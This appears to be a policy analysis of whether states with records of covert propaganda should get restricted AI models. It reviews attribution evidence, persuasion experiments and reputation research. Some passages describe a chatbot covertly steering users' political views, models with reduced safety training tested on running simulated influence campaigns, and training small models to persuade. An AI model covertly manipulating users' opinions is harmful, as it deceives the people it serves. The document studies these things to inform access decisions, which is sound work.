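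AI companies can partly check each other's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) connects an operation exposed by Anthropic with an actor that OpenAI had disrupted the year before. A tip from OpenAI later led Anthropic to the Kenyan case. Such matches are good evidence that one group used both services, but companies that see only the group's prompts may both be unable to tell who hired it.

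### Social media takedowns

Meta removes networks of accounts from Facebook and Instagram for what it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning efforts to manipulate public debate in which false accounts play a central part. The test is whether people deceive others about who they are, so a network can be removed even if its posts are true. Meta can see logins, page administrators and advertising payments, which are often enough to identify a firm or specific people. It typically reports links to "individuals associated with" an organisation, which leaves open whether the organisation approved of the operation.

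In December 2022 Meta said it had removed more than 200 networks since 2017 and traced them to 68 countries. Russia led with 34 networks, followed by Iran with 29 and Mexico with 13. These counts are by country of origin, and many of the networks were run by political parties or marketing firms. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* describes a campaign that both Meta and OpenAI traced to Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. The companies' data led them to the contractor, but the link to an Israeli ministry, which denied involvement, came from reporting by The New York Times in June 2024.

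Twitter once did more than any other platform to let outsiders check its findings. From October 2018, it published archives of posts from networks it considered state-backed, so researchers could study their content and timing. They still had to trust Twitter about the state's role, because it withheld the technical evidence. Twitter stopped publishing the archives after Elon Musk bought it in 2022, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool researchers used to follow public posts. Outsiders can now check less of what platforms report than they could in 2020.

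### Leaked documents

Leaks can supply what the companies usually lack, such as budgets, staff lists and orders. In February 2026 the journalism network Forbidden Stories and its partners published an investigation of Politology based on internal files. According to Lautman's summary, the files showed that the SVR took over the network after Prigozhin's death. The investigators identified more than 60 Russian operatives and a former senior SVR official who reportedly helped direct them. They also named two companies that allegedly hid the agency's funding. Such evidence can connect an operation to a specific agency, which Russian-language prompts alone cannot do.

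All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes two invoices for ordinary subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, at a little over €20 a month. The email addresses on them belonged to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. After the investigators passed this on, OpenAI found and suspended a cluster of connected accounts. The users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews, which would probably not have raised an alarm without the tip.

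A tip from the same investigators also led Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in Bangui, the country's capital. The user produced daily content for a local radio station, wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and forged government documents. Anthropic concluded that the user was Politology's local media coordinator and that the Russian state had directed the operation.

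This is only partly independent confirmation of the SVR's role. Anthropic could see from its own data what the user did and how the work was organised. But a chatbot account in Bangui is unlikely to reveal who funds Politology in Moscow, so the evidence for that probably still comes from the leaked files, which All Eyes on Wagner had helped to publish. If the files were wrong about the SVR, both investigations would be wrong about it.

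Leaks can also mislead because whoever chose the files may have left some out or forged others. The people who wrote the documents may have exaggerated too, as the Dark Clark operators did. Some claims are easier to test than others. The Odessa Journal's *Russian agents infiltrate Argentine media with AI disinformation* relays openDemocracy's account of documents about a 2024 campaign against Milei, which used invented experts with AI-generated faces. A reporter can look for those experts' articles in the Argentine press, but can't easily test a boast about how many voters they swayed.

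### Indictments and official attributions

Prosecutors can compel companies to hand over emails and bank records. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 web domains used in Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that cloned the websites of Western newspapers. Its affidavit quoted internal notes from a contractor, the Social Design Agency, and said the Russian presidential administration, in particular its deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko, directed the work. The affidavit covers every step from the false websites to a named official, and the public can read the evidence it quotes.

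Courts rarely test such evidence, however, because the defendants stay abroad. Governments may not mind, because a trial can reveal sensitive investigative methods. In 2018 American prosecutors charged Concord, one of Prigozhin's companies, with funding the troll factory that had interfered in the 2016 US election. Unusually, Concord sent lawyers to fight the case. In 2020, shortly before the trial, the prosecutors dropped the charges against it, partly to avoid revealing such methods.

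Intelligence agencies may have intercepts and human sources, but they usually publish only their conclusions and a level of confidence. In American usage, "high confidence" means that a judgement rests on good information from several sources, not that it is certain. In their January 2017 assessment of the 2016 US election, the CIA, FBI and NSA had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign. The CIA and FBI also had high confidence in the narrower judgement that he had tried to help Donald Trump by discrediting Hillary Clinton, but the NSA had only moderate confidence in it. A gatekeeper should ask which claim a confidence level applies to. AI companies use the same terms but may not mean the same thing by them.

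Official findings carry more weight when they agree with findings from other kinds of data. OpenAI (2025), which had traced an operation called Stop News to Russia, cited a consistent assessment by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference. The evidence about China's police is stronger. In April 2023 the US Justice Department charged 34 officers of the Ministry of Public Security with using false accounts to harass dissidents and spread propaganda. That August, Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts from a long-running pro-Chinese network, Spamouflage, and linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) then described a user whose status reports suggested that Chinese law enforcement was running covert online operations with at least hundreds of staff.

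Prosecutors, a platform and an AI company thus all attributed operations to the same part of the state. Their attributions were not fully independent, since Meta and OpenAI could read the charges, but each had its own data. By contrast, OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) labels some operations only as originating in China. It would be a mistake to attribute those to the police just because the police have run others.

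### Expert surveys and counts of states

The Digital Society Project, an academic survey run with the V-Dem Institute in Sweden, asks country experts how often a government and its agents use social media to spread misleading views or false information. Separate questions cover the government's own population and people abroad. Experts answer on a five-point scale from "extremely often" to "never, or almost never". The project uses a statistical model to adjust for experts who rate more harshly than others and to produce an estimate for each country and year, with a margin of uncertainty.

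The survey covers nearly every country, including many that no AI company has written about. But nobody can trace a score to a particular operation or check the evidence for it. Experts also read the news, so a government whose operations have made headlines may get a worse score than an equally active one that has escaped notice. The survey question covers false information, whether or not the source is hidden, so a foreign ministry that posts a lie under its own name counts, while a network of false accounts that posts only true stories arguably does not.

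The usual source for the number of states that run information operations is a series of inventories by Samantha Bradshaw, Philip Howard and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. They searched news reports and other literature for "cyber troops", meaning government or party actors tasked with manipulating public opinion online, and asked experts to check the results. They found cyber troops in 28 countries in 2017, 48 in 2018, 70 in 2019 and 81 in 2020. Some of the increase was probably real, but journalists and researchers were also looking much harder by 2020.

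The figure of 81 includes countries where only parties or politicians were active, and campaigns aimed at a country's own citizens, so it is not a count of governments that run covert campaigns abroad. The 2020 inventory found evidence of state agencies at work in 62 countries. The Oxford researchers' 2019 edition listed just seven states to which Facebook and Twitter had attributed foreign operations: China, India, Iran, Pakistan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. That number was surely too low, because it counted only what two American companies had announced.

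Diego Martin and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University used a stricter definition in a dataset they first released in 2019. It includes only coordinated campaigns that a state ran to affect a specific aspect of politics in another country, using content made to look as if it came from that country. They found 53 such campaigns between 2013 and 2018, and attributed 72 per cent of them to Russia.

These counts are now old. Meta's count of 68 countries of origin is somewhat newer, but it does not separate governments from firms and parties. The Digital Society Project has the newest data covering nearly the whole world and updates them annually, but the data are scores, so a researcher must choose a cut-off to get a number of states. A gatekeeper who asks whether a state "runs information operations" could be using a list of seven states or a list of 81, depending on the definition. The longer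 list includes a large share of the governments that might apply for access.

### Open state media and public diplomacy

Much of what governments do to influence opinion abroad is open. An embassy practices ordinary public diplomacy when it publishes its minister's speech or invites foreign students. State media such as Russia's RT broadcast under their own names, as does RFE/RL, which published Langmoen's article and which the US government has long funded. The two differ greatly in editorial independence, but viewers of either can find out who pays for it. Because these efforts are open, they should not be counted as information operations, even when the content is slanted or false.

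OpenAI and Anthropic define influence operations slightly differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts that do not reveal the true identity or intentions of those behind them. Anthropic writes that influence operations "typically" conceal their origin, which allows for some that don't.

Anthropic's case about four users who produced material for Russian state media shows the difference. One user, an employee of a state-owned outlet, had Claude write screen captions and voiceover scripts for broadcast, which is open propaganda. Another, a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, hid the source of stories by passing them through a chain of outlets so that they would seem independently confirmed, and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election. Anthropic had reasons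 to ban both users, but only the second user's conduct is evidence of deceiving people about who is speaking. A gatekeeper who reads "Russian state-media operation" in a summary would not know which kind of conduct it describes.

Someone who works in an open setting may still act covertly. The user in Bangui drafted talking points for the Russian House, a cultural centre that displays its Russian connection, but also presented scripts as the work of a Central African radio station. It makes sense to judge each activity separately, since the same office may both conduct public diplomacy and run false accounts.

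### Gaps in the record

The share of published cases traced to Russia or Iran is a poor estimate of the share of operations those governments run, because the published cases are not a random sample. Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, and these are also only the ones it found and chose to describe.

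Careless operators are easier to catch. The Dark Clark operators used AI to write reports to their boss, and Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught. Anthropic's Iranian users concealed themselves with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude where they worked. A more disciplined service could run a downloadable model on its own computers, where no AI company would see the prompts. Operators who are good at concealment are therefore more likely to be missing from the record, and they are the ones a gatekeeper has most reason to worry about.

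Some countries also get more scrutiny than others. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so operators there have to disguise their location, which may itself attract attention. An operator in a country where the service is available can log in like any other customer. Outside tips also add to the scrutiny of some countries. Tips from All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates a Russian network, led both companies to more Russian accounts. A government with no comparable group investigating it will have fewer cases against it, whatever it does. That may apply to the United States and its allies, some of which have run covert campaigns.

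Outsiders can sometimes verify one part of a case firmly and the rest not at all. In August 2026 OpenAI banned accounts from Russia that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* added that the institute had listed at least three of the council's current and former experts as affiliates, and that none of them had heard of it. The council could check this because the list named its own people. An institute that falsely listed academics from a small university in a country with few English-speaking reporters might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

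Scrutiny also changes over time. In 2025 the US government disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence and closed the State Department office that tracked foreign disinformation. A drop in official American attributions since then would not show that foreign governments have become more honest. A state with no operations attributed to it in the past two years may have stopped running them, become more careful, or come under less scrutiny.

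## How much would a better model add to a propaganda operation?

A record of propaganda can count against giving a state a restricted model for two reasons. Access might make the propaganda worse, or the record might show that the state is willing to misuse whatever it gets in other ways too. The first reason depends on uplift, which is how much more the state could do with the model than with the tools it already has. Any state can already use public chatbots, under false names if necessary, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. A gatekeeper therefore needs to know what the restricted model would add. Most research answers only part of that question, because it compares AI with human writers or with no persuasion at all.

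### Persuasion in experiments

Language models have been able to write passable propaganda for years. Goldstein and colleagues' *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024) compared articles from real foreign influence campaigns with articles by GPT‑3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, and found that both could persuade American readers.

Conversations persuade people more than articles do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. Chatting with GPT‑4o moved opinions 41 per cent more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

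Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A control group discussed a neutral topic. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even though they chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

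| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Further points by which AI moved it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

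AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, which would help a propagandist.

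When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A 1.9-point effect could still matter in a close vote, but only if an operation had held such conversations with a large part of the electorate.

### Getting an audience

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk politics for money, and the conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with features like those of ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from three American states. After the voters had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided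 3,160 of them into three groups. For one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion shifted views by about 1 percentage point, which was too small to distinguish from chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21 points.

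The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to encourage the topic. Even among people the chatbot argued with, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained argument. People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

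A determined company might do better, because the researchers told their chatbot to be restrained and did not train it specifically to persuade. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. They controlled a chatbot that people were already using, which a foreign propaganda service usually does not. Access to a restricted model would improve that service's writing, but the service would still have to get people to read it.

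An operation can start conversations itself. In one case Anthropic described in September 2026, operators aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement cloned an activist's account and used it to talk to his contacts inside Iran. Those contacts presumably trusted the activist, but this approach could reach only them.

### Results in the field

Companies' ratings of real operations also suggest that propaganda is usually limited by how much of an audience it can attract. Anthropic found that most of the content in its nine influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement. The French advertising agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 false news sites. Anthropic placed it in the second-lowest of the six categories on the Breakout Scale because it saw no sign of the material spreading beyond the network's own sites and accounts. A Turkish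 firm's platform, which ran about a thousand false accounts aimed at Malaysia, got the same rating.

The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which had a radio station, reached Category 4. Anthropic concluded that operations reached the most real people when state media carried their material. Even there, reach varied, and one Telegram post that Anthropic traced to Claude had only about 2,000 views. Dark Clark's Category 5 rating was apparently due mainly to news coverage.

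CopyCop, a Russian network of false news sites, also had trouble finding readers at first. According to Recorded Future, a security company, the network registered 120 new websites in three days in May 2024, but as of early June its new AI-generated content had received little or no amplification on social media. By September 2025, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported that material promoted by the sites and by pro-Russian influencers regularly got high engagement from real users. The influencers are a likely reason for the change, though the material may have improved too.

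These ratings probably understate what operations could achieve. Anthropic shut some operations down before they could build an audience, and operations that nobody has found have no rating. AI companies also have an interest in reporting that they caught misuse early. A widely shared story may get a high rating without changing anyone's mind, while a message to twenty officials could do a lot of damage and still be rated Category 1.

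On a rough estimate from the experiments, doubling an operation's audience would add more to its effect than using a better model. The effect on opinion is roughly the number of people reached multiplied by the average change in each. Suppose 10,000 people chat with the operation's bot, and each conversation moves opinion by 10 points. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model trained with ten times the computing power would add about 1.6 points per conversation, which would increase the total effect by 16 per cent. Reaching another 10,000 people with the old model would increase it by 100 per cent.

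### Volume, translation and staff

AI more clearly helps propagandists produce more content with fewer people. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a supposed American news site in a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word, mainly from RT and a hyperpartisan American site. On 20 September they began using AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. Some published articles still contained notes from the model, one of which named GPT‑3.

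The researchers collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 and compared the site before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline excludes the two months just before the change, when output had dropped, because including them would exaggerate the increase. The range of topics also widened. Average entropy, which is higher when an article's content is spread more evenly over different topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

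The researchers then asked 880 Americans to read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten after. Both sets persuaded readers. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators had therefore increased their output without an evident loss of quality. This is better evidence than a laboratory test because the propagandists chose the tools and wrote the instructions themselves. But the study covers only one site, and the researchers could not rule out that its operators changed something else at the same time, such as their staff or budget.

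Most of DC Weekly's articles probably served to make the site look genuine. The operation used the site to circulate more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated a false claim that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts. The researchers describe the invented stories as carefully crafted, whereas AI mass-produced the ordinary news around them. So AI helped make the site look genuine, but the study doesn't show that it made the invented stories any better.

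A model can greatly reduce the number of staff a propaganda operation needs. Russia's Internet Research Agency, the troll factory that Prigozhin funded, had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height before the 2016 US election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Anthropic found one man in rural Bangladesh whose program generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories, and queued videos for YouTube up to a month ahead. The comparison is loose because the Russian staff also ran hundreds of pages and accounts and reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, while Anthropic found no evidence that the Bangladeshi videos spread widely.

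AI translation lets the same staff address more countries. The Iranian institutions in Anthropic's report worked in six languages and planned for 20, which would once have required a team of translators. Operators also use AI for office work. According to OpenAI's June 2026 report, operators probably based in China asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins on several platforms and had it format data for spreadsheets. In Axios's *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), an investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said generative AI had cut costs enough for many more firms to offer influence services. This increase in operators may matter more than any improvement in the best ones.

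Producing more content can help a campaign even when each item is weak. People tend to believe a claim more after seeing it repeatedly, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes how campaigns exploit this by posting the same message from many accounts. AI can reword the message each time, so the repetition is harder to spot. An operation that can cheaply produce a hundred stories also has more chances that one will spread widely, as the yacht story did. But these benefits depend on platforms not removing the accounts and on readers seeing the posts.

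### What a restricted model would add

None of these gains required a restricted model. DC Weekly's operators used GPT‑3. Recorded Future reported that CopyCop now runs uncensored versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on its own computers. The influence operations that Anthropic disclosed in September all used its public models, although the company would not necessarily know about misuse of other companies' systems.

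Public models are already persuasive, and the differences between them are fairly small. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations with four of the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. Grok 4 raised it the least, by 18.8 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4 the most, by 22.4. A video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points, but it lasted a minute at most and viewers could not argue back.

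A small model can become as persuasive as a larger one if someone trains it to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used more than 56,000 conversations to train a model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. They then had a version of Llama small enough for a laptop write at least 12 replies at each turn, and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT‑4o. Giving models personal information about the user added less than 1 point. A state with a propaganda budget could probably afford to gather such conversations and would need nobody's permission to train on them.

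Restricted models may be more useful for running a whole campaign. In April 2026 Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and carry out influence operations on their own. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the results, describes a simulated social network with moderators and opponents, and two tasks with 70 success criteria each. Anthropic used versions of the models with less safety training to measure raw ability.

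| Model | Access | Discouraging a candidate's voters | Inflaming social divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Restricted | 59.5% of criteria met | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Public | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Public | 41.8% | 34.0% |

The restricted model led the best public one in this test by about 5 points on one task and 8 on the other. Anthropic's next public model, Opus 4.7, soon caught up to some extent. Without safeguards, it also completed more than half the tasks, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). The company judged that Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview would both still need substantial human direction. Mythos Preview was weak at managing networks of false personas and coordinating their posts, which are the skills an operation needs to find an audience. In July Anthropic reported that, on an updated test, a version of Opus 5 without refusal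 training remained "well below" the ability to run an operation by itself. However, AI agents are improving quickly, so this part of the estimate is the most likely to go out of date.

Recipients would not normally get the versions used in that test. Mythos Preview with its usual safety training refused both tasks from the start. The safeguards that Anthropic lifts for recipients of Mythos 5 cover high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Lifting them helps people find software flaws but does little to help them write posts for false accounts.

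Hacking could be an important exception. A model that is good at breaking into systems could help a propagandist steal real emails to leak, or take over accounts and websites that already have an audience. It might therefore help propaganda reach more readers, which better writing does not do. A state that has published stolen documents would gain more from a restricted cyber model than a state that has only run false accounts, so a gatekeeper should treat the two track records differently.

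The same would be true of a model built for persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the 2026 experiments on expert persuaders, does not allow most of the transcripts to be released, partly because someone could train persuasive models on them and the measured changes in opinion. An applicant's propaganda record would be directly relevant to whether it should get access to such transcripts or to a model trained on them.

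A record of propaganda bears much less on access to the models that companies restrict now. Suppose the ministry that ran the false farmers applies for a cyber model to protect its country's power grid, and the gatekeeper refuses because of the farmers. The ministry can still write their posts with a public chatbot or a downloaded model, and will probably reach about as many people as before. Unless the ministry also steals documents or hijacks accounts, the refusal prevents little propaganda. The record then matters mainly as a sign of the ministry's character and of what else it might do with the model.

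## Does a state's past conduct predict what it does next?

A gatekeeper who uses a state's propaganda record to predict other misuse assumes that states repeat their past conduct, and that a state that deceives foreign audiences is also more likely to hack, spy on dissidents or work on banned weapons. There is good evidence that some states keep running information operations after someone exposes them, but much weaker evidence that propaganda goes together with other misconduct.

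### The dispute over reputation

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades over whether governments judge one another by past conduct. Most of them study resolve, a state's willingness to risk war to get what it wants. The usual Cold War view, associated with the American economist Thomas Schelling, was that a state could soon expect a challenge in Europe if it backed down in Asia.

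Mercer, in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), tested that view on crises before the First World War and rejected it. Drawing on social psychology, he argued that observers attribute conduct they dislike to character and conduct they welcome to circumstance. Leaders therefore see a rival that stands firm as stubborn by nature, but if it backs down they attribute this to the situation, so the rival does not get a reputation for weakness. A gatekeeper who reasoned this way would take a rival's use of fake accounts as proof of bad character. If an ally ran similar accounts against a common enemy, the gatekeeper might welcome them and attribute them to the pressure of events.

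*Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* examines how militant Islamists saw American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world. It argues that bias can keep observers from seeing an opponent as resolute even when it stands firm, so observers may be even more biased than Mercer thought.

In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press studied the crises before the Second World War, the confrontations over Berlin and the Cuban Missile Crisis. He found that leaders judged an opponent's threats by whether it had the power to carry them out and enough at stake to want to, rather than by whether it had kept its word before. In the 1930s, Press argues, German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. A gatekeeper who reasoned this way would spend less time on a state's past operations and more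 on what it could gain now by misusing the model.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, object that Press studied the wrong moment. By the time a crisis starts, leaders' view of the opponent's interests already reflects what they know of its past conduct, so they have little reason to mention that conduct. It should matter more before the crisis, when a government decides whether to start a dispute at all.

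They tested this on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. A country that had given way without using force scored 1 the next year, and its score then fell by 0.1 a year until it reached zero. That rate of decline is an assumption about how fast old conduct loses relevance, but they got similar results with other measures.

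A country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded in ten years. Part of this gap arises because some countries get into more disputes of every kind, but the likelihood was still more than double after the researchers allowed for that. A recent military victory had the opposite effect, as a country with no victory in the past ten years was 50 per cent more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

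So governments do seem to act on one another's past conduct. But the study measures how others treat a country that backed down, and whether that country backs down again is closer to what a gatekeeper needs to know. In one of the study's examples, Argentina's foreign minister wrongly inferred from Britain's record that it would not fight if Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. He reasoned that Britain had made deals over colonial questions ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. After the invasion, Britain sent a task force and retook the islands.

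Research on promise-keeping is closer to the gatekeeper's problem, because a recipient promises to follow terms of use. In an article for general readers in War on the Rocks, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite findings that countries that honour their alliances attract more partners and get better terms from them. These findings are also about how partners respond, but a government that picks an unreliable ally suffers for the mistake, so it has some reason to judge carefully.

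### Leaders and states

The people responsible for a state's past conduct may have left office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, tested how much observers think that matters. They had 1,804 Americans read online about a dispute between Country A and Country B. The researchers randomly varied whether A had stood firm or backed down in earlier crises, whether it had done so under the same leader or a different one, and whether that leader had complete control over foreign policy or very little.

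Respondents put the chance that State A would stand firm at 80 per cent if it had done so before, and at 35 per cent if it had backed down. When the leader had complete control, A's past conduct changed the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office, and by 28 points if A had a new one. The part of the reputation specific to the leader was about 1.5 times as large when the leader controlled policy as when the leader had little say. A second experiment, which described a confrontation between the United States and Iran in detail, produced the same pattern with a smaller effect for leaders.

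Because the experiment used an imaginary country, it shows how people reason but not whether they reason well. The argument behind it is still useful. Predictions from past conduct are most accurate when they are based on the record of whoever makes the decisions. When a dictator who decided everything falls, the state's old record should become much less predictive. It should lose less predictive value where the same officials and institutions stay in place. Governments don't seem to make much of this distinction in practice. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo detected no difference in how often countries were challenged between cases where the leader who had backed down was still in power and cases where that leader had left.

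Covert operations can outlive the people who built them. Politology continued after Prigozhin's death, apparently under the SVR. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes another Russian operation with technical links to his old network. In July and August 2026, about three years after he died, accounts tied to that operation spread four false stories about the Baltic states. The work probably continued because the state still had a use for it.

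### What states do after exposure

Doppelganger, the Russian campaign that cloned Western newspapers' websites, has survived repeated penalties. Meta exposed it in 2022. The European Union sanctioned its contractor, the Social Design Agency, in 2023, and the US Justice Department seized its domains in 2024. EU DisinfoLab (2024), a research group in Brussels, concluded that defenders had managed to "wound but not kill" the operation. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) still described it as using Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda in Europe.

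According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the campaign's daily activity suddenly stopped in late January 2026. It resumed in March, now targeting Hungary, which was about to hold an election, and by late May it had returned to French and German audiences. Its operators had meanwhile started smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. A gatekeeper who checked in February might have concluded that the operators had given up.

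Exposure may even have helped the contractor. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study of more than 3,000 leaked documents from the agency, concluded that outsiders had overestimated the campaign's impact and that the agency had exploited countermeasures to strengthen its position. A client in Moscow can't easily measure opinion in Germany, so it may well take foreign alarm as a sign that the campaign is working.

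Operations linked to other states have also continued after bans or exposure. ISD's *Sophisticated or just persistent* reports that the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage returned with new accounts after each ban and posted much the same material. Riddell, Graf and Foster (2021), in *Exposure, Enforcement, and Then What?*, followed two operations linked to Russia and one to Iran, all of which continued after exposure. The Iranian one had published personal details of American officials involved in the 2020 election. The FBI blamed Iran, and within weeks a new website appeared whose authors claimed to be "American patriots".

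Turkey, a NATO member, is a less certain case. In June 2020 Twitter removed a network linked to Turkey's ruling party. In *Information Operations in Turkey*, Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021) then found live accounts that appeared to belong to the same network. Twitter later suspended about 30 per cent of them, but some of the others may have belonged to genuine supporters. Western operations can also last for years. *Unheard Voice*, by Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory, covers five years of pro-Western campaigns, although these came before Twitter and Meta removed the accounts in 2022.

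An operation that loses its accounts on one platform can also continue on another. Stanford's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* started from accounts that Meta had exposed and found 21 similar ones on X, 10 of which were still active in May 2024.

Researchers mostly chose these cases because the operation came back. Riddell and colleagues say that other operators close down at once, and few people would write a report on an operation that simply stopped. Gaps in disclosure also distort the evidence. X's 2026 takedown of suspected Chinese accounts was its first public one in years, according to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (2026).

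*Trends in Online Influence Efforts* (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2020) extended an earlier Princeton count to 76 foreign campaigns and 20 domestic ones. Russia ran 64 per cent of the foreign campaigns, 13 of them against the United States, and was the only state to start new ones in 2019. Foreign campaigns lasted 2.7 years on average, with a median of two. An operation documented five years ago has therefore probably ended, but a state that has run several has quite likely started another since.

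The dataset does not track what a sponsor did after exposure, so nobody can use it to calculate how often exposed states stop. Even the newer version ends in early 2021 (Martin, Shapiro and Ilhardt, 2023, *Introducing the Online Political Influence Efforts dataset*).

A state may continue a propaganda campaign after exposure because of its circumstances rather than its character. In an earlier threat report, Meta calls such persistence "expected" from a campaign that the Russian presidential administration directs in wartime. That is close to Press's view, since Russia has an interest in weakening support for Ukraine and the means to try. Both explanations predict more propaganda while the war lasts. Their forecasts differ only after the war, when a state driven by circumstances would cut back and one driven by character would look for another target.

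Persistence after account deletions is also weak evidence of how a state would respond to a serious penalty, because operators can easily replace the accounts. The same state might keep to its terms of use if breaking them meant losing access to a model that its own defenders relied on.

### From propaganda to other misuse

The reputation studies give some reason to doubt that one kind of conduct predicts another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had backed down over territory the year before was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over other issues had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. Governments apparently treat conduct on one issue as weak evidence about another, even though two disputes between states have more in common than a false news site and a computer break-in.

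Other scholars think that conduct in one area can help predict conduct in another. In *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, Goldfien, Joseph and McManus argue that a leader's choices at home can affect the leader's reputation abroad, perhaps as much as past foreign policy does. In their theory, the effect depends on whether a choice helps observers predict behaviour in a crisis. A gatekeeper could apply the same test to an information operation by asking what it reveals about whether the state would misuse a model.

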